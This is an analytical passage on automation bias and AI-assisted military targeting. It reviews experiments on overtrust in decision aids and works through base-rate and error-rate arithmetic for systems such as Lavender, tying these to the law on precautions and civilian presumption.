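Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave people an air-defence task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An aid gave some participants status information and others recommendations, and it was sometimes wrong. Its errors hurt performance more when they came as recommendations.

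*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) tested 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A wrong instruction may be worse than none because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings.

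A likely reason for the difference is that an instruction makes a pilot reason backwards, from the action to the condition that would justify it, and there is little time for that on an approach. A pilot who reads instead that ice is forming on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft is handling before acting.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared aids that recommend a decision with aids that only organise information, using a simulated ground-targeting task. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. A reliable aid made them faster. When an aid that was right 80 percent of the time made a mistake, people's accuracy fell more if it had given recommendations than if it had only organised information. With an aid that was right 60 percent of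 the time, accuracy fell with both types.

An aid's good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A targeting officer who has seen 200 correct detections in a row has little practical reason to expect the 201st to be wrong.

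These studies are small, with nine pilots per group in one and 18 participants in another, but their results agree across three different tasks. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. A military might still choose recommendations because they save time whenever they are right, which may be nearly always. That is reasonable for choosing a supply route but harder to defend for choosing whom to bomb, where the rare error harms other people.

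The wording of a label can also turn a status display into a recommendation. An officer who reads "Five lorries, canvas covers, arrived 06:10" still has to decide whether the lorries are a military objective, but one who reads "military vehicles" has been given most of the answer.

### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would follow advice that contained no information. First 135 students in a laboratory and then 423 adults online played the operator of an armed drone. Beforehand they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

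In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot, which had introduced itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

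| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the machine disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance. If people are right 65 percent of the time, a machine that contradicts them at random will mostly contradict correct answers, so deferring to it makes them less accurate.

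The robot's agreement also had an effect, although it carried no information. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. An officer who feels sure after the software agrees may likewise be mistaking its agreement for extra evidence.

Many participants behaved sensibly given what they believed. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who are that unsure should defer to a better judge. Their mistake was to believe the robot was a better judge without having seen any record of its accuracy. A targeting officer who knows only that the software is "advanced" is in much the same position.

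The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when a humanlike robot contradicted them and 65.1 percent when a machine contradicted them in a plain text box, which is close to how a targeting screen works. The direction of the advice mattered more, as participants changed their answers less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. This may mean people resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire.

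Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But participants in their own study committed to an answer first and still reversed most of the answers that were contradicted, so answering first gives partial protection at best. It would at least leave a record that the officer had judged the target differently before seeing the software's recommendation.

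Switching the aid off may not restore independent judgment. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after they lost access to it, and extended the error to ambiguous cases. If a military checks its software by occasionally having the same analysts work without it, those analysts may already have learned the software's mistakes.

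### Nine countries and one military academy

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. A team member then offered advice, and respondents could change their answer. The survey described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

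Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time overall, but the rate was probably closer to 45 percent when the advice contradicted them. The advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it must have matched the respondent's first answer and given no reason to switch.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch to its advice. They did so 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not enough to know where it fails. If so, a short introductory course could make officers rely on AI more than no course would.

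The curve measures switching, though, which is not an error when the advice is correct. Its upper end is also based on few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 respondents from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, because in those a respondent could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

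Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the paper's model predicts 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Both rates are far below those Holbrook and colleagues found, perhaps because these respondents could check the advice, while the drone operators could only try to remember a symbol they had seen briefly. If so, access to the underlying evidence protects people better than warnings do.

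The academy's teaching about military technology and working with AI may partly explain the cadets' results, but the comparison cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, the cadets were better at the task from the start (77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent for the comparison group), and the surveys were three years apart, during which the public gained experience with chatbots.

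Cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds respectively. These rates probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues count 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 or so one would expect if they included every round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine test conditions). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, and a cadet who keeps a shared answer has not rejected any advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

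The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent), while the matched public hardly responded to this information. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets were responding to an assurance that had no bearing on accuracy. Kahn and colleagues take their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a military that tests its systems honestly.

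Distrust also depends on the subject of the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". In targeting, this caution may come too late, because an officer who would never let software decide whether two deaths are excessive may still accept its statement that the building is a command post where nobody lives, which leaves the officer little to judge.

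### What students can show about commanders

None of these experiments measures how often commanders approve bad strikes. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could adequately stand in for military personnel, because junior personnel do such identification work and there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. The later West Point comparison, by two of the same researchers, found that future officers did differ from the public.

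The experiments are better evidence about causes because researchers assigned people to conditions at random. Their results can show that a wrong command does more damage than wrong status information, or that a worthless second opinion changes decisions. Such effects are not limited to novices. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots, and Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded from a wide review that automation bias also affects experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The cadets' results suggest that training might still reduce it.

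Real officers know the terrain and the enemy, can ask colleagues, and may have to answer for a mistake, which should make them more careful than participants in a laboratory. Other differences should make them less careful. The experimental aids were wrong about half the time, whereas a good targeting aid would be wrong so rarely that people would stop expecting errors. Participants made 10 or 12 decisions, while an officer may make hundreds in a week without learning which were mistakes. Commanders also often read a summary without seeing the video.

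In the drone and aircraft experiments, people formed their own view before they received the advice, whereas Maven's yellow boxes are already on the video when the analyst looks at it, so the analyst has no earlier judgment to defend. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Evidence on errors of omission, such as missing civilians the aid didn't flag, comes mainly from cockpit studies like the one by Skitka and colleagues.

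Some rubber-stamping may come from policy rather than psychology. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers, not the operator's bias. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) repeats press reports that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had nominated. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. In either account, somebody with authority decided how much checking was enough, and a better interface would not change that decision.

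### Minutes per target

Checking recommendations takes time, and the more of them a user receives, the less time there is to check each one. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most of a working day in a targeting cell. The ICRC adds that one system may now merge several analyses that different people used to carry out, leaving the user to decide only whether to rely on the system.

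If a proper review of one target takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 500 reviewer-hours. Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts work only 120 hours a day in total, so reviewing all 1,000 targets in one day would leave 7.2 minutes for each. The 30 minutes is an assumption, since no military has published a figure. The table applies it to the first day of the Iran campaign, the top of the range that CSIS gave for later days, and the Pentagon's average.

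| Targets in a day | Reviewer-hours needed | Reviewers needed on 12-hour shifts | Time per target with ten reviewers | Time per target if one commander approves all of them in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 42 | 7.2 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 500 | 250 | 21 | 14.4 minutes | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| 340 | 170 | 15 | 21.2 minutes | 2 minutes 7 seconds |

Only 42 trained reviewers could give each of 1,000 targets half an hour. A large military that doesn't have that many reviewers has chosen not to assign them.

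A commander who approved all 1,000 recommendations alone would have 43 seconds for each, enough to read a summary but not to examine the evidence behind it. Militaries avoid this by delegating approvals to several officers, but the more they delegate, the more junior the officers who weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.

Militaries also prepare many targets months or years before a war, which can shorten the final review. The Iran campaign began from an existing list. If 800 of the 1,000 targets had complete files and needed only a five-minute check that nothing had changed, while the other 200 needed the full half hour, the total would fall to about 167 hours, or 14 reviewers. Rereading the old file is not enough for that check, because the file cannot show what has happened since it was written. The reviewer needs a recent look at the target, as the Chora case showed.

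### Can a self-imposed pace excuse missing precautions?

Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, and a shortage of time can make a precaution impracticable. An attacker might therefore argue that at 1,000 strikes a day nobody could have looked at each target for half an hour. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, but argues that an attacker should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Otherwise the duty to verify would shrink each time a military bought faster software. The problem will spread because other armies want the same speed. Human Rights Watch cites ASGARD, a prototype that the British army tested in Estonia in 2025 and presented as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes.

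The argument must account for the real military value that speed can have. Feasibility depends partly on military considerations, and a fast campaign may destroy missile launchers before they fire or end the fighting sooner. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia left commanders some discretion over how to use their resources, and none of the rulings discussed earlier sets the number of reviewers a state must employ. It is also often unclear who set the pace. Almost any attack could have come later, so calling the pressure "self-imposed" does little to resolve the question.

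A more useful test is to ask, for each target, what the attacker would have lost by waiting another half hour. If the target was a mobile launcher preparing to fire, the people it was about to hit might have died, and the enemy had set the deadline. A building that had been on a target list for three years would still have been there half an hour later.

The need for surprise is the attacker's best argument for rushing reviews, but it doesn't justify leaving them until the last night. If the first wave has to hit hundreds of fixed sites at once, delaying one strike could expose the rest. Even then, an attacker that chooses the day of the first strike can finish its reviews beforehand, and then needs only a fresh check of each site shortly before the attack. The argument is even weaker after the first wave.

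Militaries also already know how to slow down. Citing US Army guidance, the ICRC notes that "tactical patience" is a recognised technique for reducing civilian casualties. It is hard to call a precaution impracticable when an army teaches it to its own soldiers. In the Chora case, the Taliban had set the pace of the fighting, yet the court still required the state to justify its choice of target. A state that had set the pace itself could hardly expect a more lenient standard, and for a fixed target it would also have to explain why the strike could not wait.

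## How sure the system is, and of what

Even with half an hour for each target, a reviewer can misread the system's confidence figure. In an ICRC example of the output militaries hope for, the system predicts with 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. This output contains four claims: that the object is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, that it is a threat, and that long-range artillery is the best response. The software may have calculated the 85 percent for "tank" alone, by comparing the vehicle with tanks in its training images, but an officer will probably apply the figure to all four claims.

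Even for "tank" alone, the figure could mean either that the software finds 85 of every 100 tanks or that 85 of every 100 vehicles it labels as tanks really are tanks. An officer deciding about one vehicle needs to know what share of the "tank" labels are correct. A developer's test report may give the share of tanks found, which can be far higher.

### One program, two very different lists

Suppose software screens 100,000 people to find members of an armed group whom the law allows an attacker to target. Four measures describe how well it performs.

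| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | targets flagged ÷ all targets |
| False positive rate | non-targets flagged ÷ all non-targets |
| Base rate | all targets ÷ everyone screened |
| Share of flagged people who are targets | targets flagged ÷ everyone flagged |

Statisticians call the last measure the positive predictive value. It follows from the other three:

share correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

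Suppose the software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, and it is run in two districts that differ only in how many members live there.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Targets among 100,000 people | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Targets flagged | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Non-targets flagged | 4,500 | 4,900 |
| Everyone flagged | 13,500 | 6,700 |
| Share of flagged people who are targets | 67% | 27% |

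In the second district almost three quarters of the people on the list are not targets, although the software works exactly as well as in the first. It flags nearly all the targets and 5 percent of the non-targets, but there are so many non-targets that the false alarms outnumber the correct flags. For 90 percent of the list to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent, or one false alarm for every 490 non-targets.

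The base rate also falls as a campaign goes on. If everyone flagged in the first district is killed or flees, 86,500 people remain, of whom 1,000 are members. A second program of the same quality, using different data, would then produce a list on which only about 17 percent of the names were correct.

A system has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the items it marks "80%" are correct. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c for every value of c. Calibration is useful, but a calibrated system can still be uninformative. If 2 percent of the people in the second district are members, a program that gave everyone there a 2 percent chance of membership would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish members from non-members.

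Calibration in one place also often fails to hold in another. After tests in the first district, a developer could honestly label each flagged person "67%". In the second district the label should be "27%", and someone would have to estimate the new base rate to correct it. For an armed group that hides among civilians, that estimate may be little better than a guess.

### Lavender and the meaning of its scores

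The best known case of such screening is Israel's Lavender system. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One officer described the 20-second checks mentioned earlier, which were done only to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases.

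Human Rights Watch (2024) traced the likely technique to a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, a method for cases in which analysts have some confirmed examples and a large population about which they know nothing. The software identifies traits that the confirmed members share and searches for them in everyone else. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, explain that the system converts the resulting statistical likeness to known cases into its score. Officers choose the score threshold.

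A likeness is not a probability. In the simplest version of the method, the software estimates how likely it is that someone with these traits is already on the list of confirmed members. If the confirmed members are a random selection of all members, then:

software's output = share of members already confirmed × probability that this person is a member

So an output of 0.2 would mean an 80 percent chance of membership if the army had confirmed a quarter of all members, but only 40 percent if it had confirmed half. An army searching for unknown members does not know what share it has confirmed. The confirmed members are also unlikely to be a random sample, since the first ones found may be the most senior or the most careless with their phones. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether Lavender corrects for any of this.

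Published descriptions disagree on what the score measures. Human Rights Watch describes it as the suspected likelihood that someone belongs to an armed group. Woodcock refers to membership in such a group or "closeness" to it, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) refers to the inferred likelihood that someone poses a threat. The passage that Wolf quotes from +972 refers to activity in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. These differences matter in law because fighting for the military wing makes a person a lawful target, but closeness to it does not, even for a cousin who shares a flat with a fighter.

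### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that the database is not a list of operatives whom the army may attack and that analysts must examine each target independently. The AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024) reproduces the statement.

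In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) argues that the two accounts are partly compatible, because the military describes what the tools are for and the anonymous officers describe how colleagues used them under pressure. He points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say that such tools serve only a very preliminary stage, after which senior intelligence officers and lawyers review the proposals and sometimes reject them. In a reply, a former military lawyer objected that Elliott had treated unnamed sources as factually accurate.

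Some claims have stronger evidence than others. The 2023 presentation is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the army has software for predicting who is a terrorist, though Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the tool presented was Lavender or a related one. The error rate and the 20-second checks, which Kahn and colleagues doubt, rest on the anonymous officers' accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military gives outsiders access to its systems.

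### What a "10 percent error" could mean

Suppose that the officers reported the figure correctly. It could still describe at least four different things.

| Possible meaning of "10%" | Consequence for Lavender |
|---|---|
| Of the people marked, 10% were not members | About 3,700 of 37,000 people wrongly marked |
| Of all non-members scored, 10% were marked | Well over 100,000 people marked, far more than the reported total |
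| Of all real members, 10% were missed | No information about how many people were wrongly marked |
| Of everyone scored, 10% were misclassified | Worse than marking nobody, if fewer than 10% of residents were members |

The figure's reported origin suggests that it measures the share of people on the list who were wrongly marked. According to a passage of Abraham's article that iSideWith reposted, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, about two weeks into the war. They found Lavender 90 percent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then authorised its sweeping use.

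Drawing a random sample from the list was a sensible way to measure the right quantity, and better than quoting a developer's sensitivity figure. But the result is less exact than it looks. If the sample had 300 people, sampling error means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people on the list.

The checkers could also have been wrong. If they judged each person by the same phone contacts that had raised that person's score, they would have confirmed many of the software's mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas is also broader than membership of its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration too, so a payroll clerk at a ministry could count as a correct result in the sample and still be a civilian.

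An average accuracy figure can hide large differences within a list. Suppose a list has 1,000 people with very high scores, of whom 95 percent are real members, and 500 people just above the threshold, of whom 80 percent are. The whole list is 90 percent correct, but one in five of the people near the threshold is there by mistake. An officer reviewing one of those 500 people needs the accuracy figure for that group.

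The threshold matters even more. Wolf imagines a set of traits where anyone who shows all of them is 99 percent likely to be a target, but only half of the real targets show them all. An army that requires every trait will miss the other half, so it has a military reason to accept partial matches, and each time it loosens the requirement, more civilians are flagged as targets. The table extends Wolf's example with invented figures for the district with 2,000 targets and 98,000 other people.

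| Threshold | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 80 | 1,500 | 490 | 75% |
| 70 | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 4,710 names to the list, and only 300 of them are targets. A sample taken at a threshold of 90 would include none of the added names. Elliott relays the officers' allegation that Unit 8200 loosened Lavender's search parameters in the first weeks of the war. If it did so after analysts drew their sample, the 90 percent accuracy figure no longer applied to the list in use.

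Intelligence officers were under pressure to produce more names. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. In that account, the prime minister asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled that superiors "were always pressuring us, to provide more targets". A movable threshold lets an army meet such a demand without new intelligence. The person approving a strike should therefore see the current threshold, the date it last changed and the error rate measured since.

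### From a name on a list to a house

A lawful strike requires finding the person as well as naming them correctly. In Wolf's scheme, locating the person is the last of five stages, each with its own errors.

| Stage | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Members of the military wing are lawful targets | The class includes people with civilian jobs |
| Choice of method | Software nominates and an operator confirms | A slower method would have made fewer mistakes |
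| Choice of features | Frequent changes of phone, a chat group shared with a known militant | Civilians show the same features |
| Classification | The score exceeds the threshold and the operator agrees | A software fault, or an operator who misses a false positive |
| Identification and location | The person's phone has arrived at a family home | Somebody else has the phone, or the phone is next door |

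Few of the features such a system uses make a person a lawful target in themselves. Wolf calls the rest *proxy features*, which tend to accompany membership but do not constitute it. A uniform is also a proxy, and in a war between regular armies it is so reliable that the remaining error hardly matters. Changing phones often is a weak one. Software can combine many weak proxies into a stronger indication, but the officer then has to rely on a correlation instead of an observed act.

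Wolf rightly recommends measuring the "rate of false positives" before using any set of features, but the article uses the phrase in two senses. It defines the rate as the share of all non-targets who are wrongly classified as targets, then gives the example of a system in which two of every ten people classified as targets are not targets, which is a share of the people on the list. A busy officer could easily confuse the two measures as well, so a display should state the measure in words, for example "of 100 people on this list, about 10 are not members".

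A human check helps only as far as it catches wrong names. Confirming that a person is male catches the women whom the software marked by mistake but not the men. If an analyst instead read the underlying evidence, rejecting 80 percent of the false positives and wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the real targets, the share of correct names would rise from 67 to 90 percent in the district with a 10 percent base rate. With a 2 percent base rate, it would rise from 27 to 64 percent, so more than a third of the approved names would still be wrong after a competent review.

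The location stage adds errors of its own. A program reportedly called "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of marked people and alerts operators when one enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The organization considers phone data too inaccurate for this purpose because people in a war zone change devices and numbers, and neither cell-tower data nor a phone's GPS alone can locate a person precisely enough. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), the introduction to a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, reports that in many cases the person the army meant to kill was not in the house.

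Suppose that 90 percent of the names on the list are correct, that the phone belongs to the named person in 95 percent of those cases, and that when it does, the person is in the house at the moment of the strike 90 percent of the time. The chance that the strike finds a real member at home is then

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

Of 100 such strikes, 10 would be aimed at someone who is not a member. Four or five more would follow a phone that someone else is using, and eight or nine would hit a house the member had left. In total, almost a quarter of the strikes would have the wrong target or miss the intended one, even though each figure looks reassuring on its own.

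The multiplication is valid only if each figure was measured on cases where the earlier stages were correct. If a military measured the three rates separately, the combined figure could lie anywhere between 75 and 90 percent, depending on how often the errors coincide. They may coincide often. For example, if a young man has inherited his uncle's phone, the uncle's old contacts may raise the nephew's score, and the aircraft will then follow the same phone to the nephew's house. The ICRC warns of such "cascading errors", in which a mistake in one function carries over into all the later ones.

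The calculation doesn't account for whether affiliates are lawful targets, and software can be 90 percent accurate at finding affiliates even if some of them are not. If one in ten of the people correctly identified had a purely civilian role, the 77 percent would fall to about 69 percent. A legal adviser is better placed than a data scientist to notice this, but only if the display defines who counts as an affiliate.

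### How much doubt the law allows

In cases of doubt, Article 50(1) of AP I presumes that any person is a civilian, but Article 52(3) presumes civilian status only for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes". In the walled-yard example, Article 50(1) clearly protects the drivers if their status is doubtful, but it is arguable whether Article 52(3) covers a canvas-covered lorry.

Neither article states how much doubt is enough. States have not accepted that any doubt at all will do, a reading under which an army could hardly ever attack fighters without uniforms. When it ratified AP I, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption for persons applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The judges in the Galić case asked whether it was reasonable,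 in the attacker's circumstances, to believe that the person was a combatant. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities calls for the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances.

None of these formulas sets a percentage, and there are good reasons not to set one. A soldier under fire from a window may have to shoot at someone who is probably, but not certainly, the gunman. The same degree of doubt is much harder to accept when the person is asleep at home and the attacker could keep watching for another day. The attacker can reasonably achieve more certainty in the second case, so the remaining doubt is partly the attacker's choice.

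Wolf treats the threshold as a question of feasibility and argues that a commander should quantify how many civilians a stricter threshold would spare and how many real targets it would lose, then weigh one against the other. This is useful because it makes the commander look at both numbers, but it becomes dangerous if the need for more targets determines who counts as a civilian. Whether someone belongs to the armed wing does not depend on the army's need for targets, and Wolf accepts that a method must meet a minimum standard of distinction before this weighing begins.

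Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues that ranking Gaza's population conflicts with the presumption of civilian status. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that the scores create a presumption that people are military objectives, when the law presumes they are civilians. This objection is strong if a score above the threshold is enough to make someone a target, but weaker if analysts use the score only to decide whose file to open first, as the Israeli military says, because investigating people does not deny their civilian status. Whether the use of such a system is lawful therefore depends heavily on what people do after the scoring and before a strike.

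On a list that is 27 percent correct, each person is more likely to be a civilian than a target, and no reading of Article 50 permits an attack on that basis. A figure of 77 percent for someone at home would also be hard to defend if a feasible check could raise it. At 90 percent the case is closer, and advocates of such systems can fairly reply that human analysts make mistakes too, often without anyone counting them. But a commander who approves all 37,000 names on a list with a 10 percent error rate knows in advance that about 3,700 of those people are not members. Ben Daniel objects that the law examines attacks one at a time, so each approval can look defensible even when the total does not. With an error rate for the whole list, the person who authorises its use can at least see the total.

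The ICRC considers relying solely on one system's output unlikely to satisfy the obligation to assess the available information. A well-calibrated confidence score of 95 percent would not change that if a second, independent source was available.

### Do people use a confidence figure well?

People respond to a system's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI whose certainty was sometimes high and sometimes low.

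Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice was correct affected their confidence less, and adding an explanation did not affect it. The differences are modest, but they suggest that greater certainty in an AI makes its users more confident, which is useful only if that certainty is justified. This matters for platforms such as Maven, whose language models can express certainty in fluent prose even when no measured error rate supports it.

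Knowing a system's overall record does not guarantee that people will use the system well either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. After seeing its answer, participants were right only 49.8 percent of the time, so they must often have rejected good advice. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8 percent, although their confidence had grown. People who felt surer at the start were less likely to adopt a conflicting recommendation. The study was small (its test statistics suggest about 27 participants), but it gives reason not to assume that an officer who has read a test report will give it the right weight.

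The content of the advice also matters. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) had people evaluate statements that an AI had classified as truthful or deceptive, at five levels of confidence from "indecisive" to "very confident". The AI was right 54 percent of the time for one group and 89 percent for the other. People wrongly rejected confident judgments that someone was lying. This reluctance to accept an accusation might protect civilians if it carried over to targeting, but judging whether a stranger is lying in an online study is very different from reviewing a suspected enemy in wartime.

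Some experiments replace the single answer with a set of possible ones, such as "military lorry, civilian lorry or bus". A technique called conformal prediction adjusts the length of the set so that it contains the right answer in, say, 95 percent of cases on average. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) found that people were more accurate with these sets than with lists of fixed length. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang et al., 2024) found no advantage on easy images but some on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were short. Sets could be useful to a targeting officer because they can show "civilian lorry" as a possibility, whereas a single label marked "87%" doesn't show what else the object might be.

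Confidence in a system is also different from confidence in a case. Extensive testing shows how a system has performed in the past, but not its confidence level for the object on the screen. An officer needs both pieces of information, because that level can be high or low however well the system has been tested.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience to discount an overconfident system. It used AIs with misleading confidence signals, including one that was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. Participants learned immediately after each judgment whether they had been correct, but few targeting officers get such feedback. After a strike on a house, it may take months to establish who was inside, and the officer who approved the strike may never find out.

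### When the number itself is wrong

A confidence figure is least reliable in conditions that the developers did not test. Many image classifiers divide 100 percent among the labels they were trained on. A model trained only on tanks, military lorries and cars has no label for a grain harvester, and it may label one a tank with 90 percent confidence because a tank is the nearest match. The officer sees the same number as for a real tank. An enemy can also exploit this weakness by changing its behaviour or building decoys, and the ICRC warns that such deception can quickly make training data obsolete.

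War can change what a feature means almost overnight. Human Rights Watch, citing a 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, lists repeated changes of phone or address among the traits that could raise a person's suspicion score. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave their homes within 24 hours. After that, a change of address was a sign that someone had obeyed the order. It is not publicly known whether Lavender used this feature or whether anyone adjusted it. A system that kept the old weighting would have raised the scores of displaced families, and its displayed confidence would not have revealed the problem unless someone had retested the system after the evacuation.

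Bias in the training data causes a similar failure. Wolf describes software trained on data in which most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. The software may learn to treat membership in the first group as a sign of being a target, and will then misclassify civilians if an army uses it in a region where they belong to that group.

False precision is easier to fix. Suppose the five lorries have a score of 87 because 35 of 40 earlier detections with similar scores turned out to be military. With so few detections, the true rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower, so the difference between a lorry at 87 and one at 84 is meaningless. The display could instead show that 35 of 40 similar detections were correct in tests in open desert last March. An officer looking at a walled yard in a town would then see that the tests took place in a very different setting.

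## Where the information came from and how old it is

A system that performs very well in tests can still give a target a high score based on ten-year-old data. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The United States is the only party to the war known to use Tomahawks, and a preliminary American inquiry found US forces probably responsible. They were attacking an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next door, and American target data still listed the school building as part of the base.

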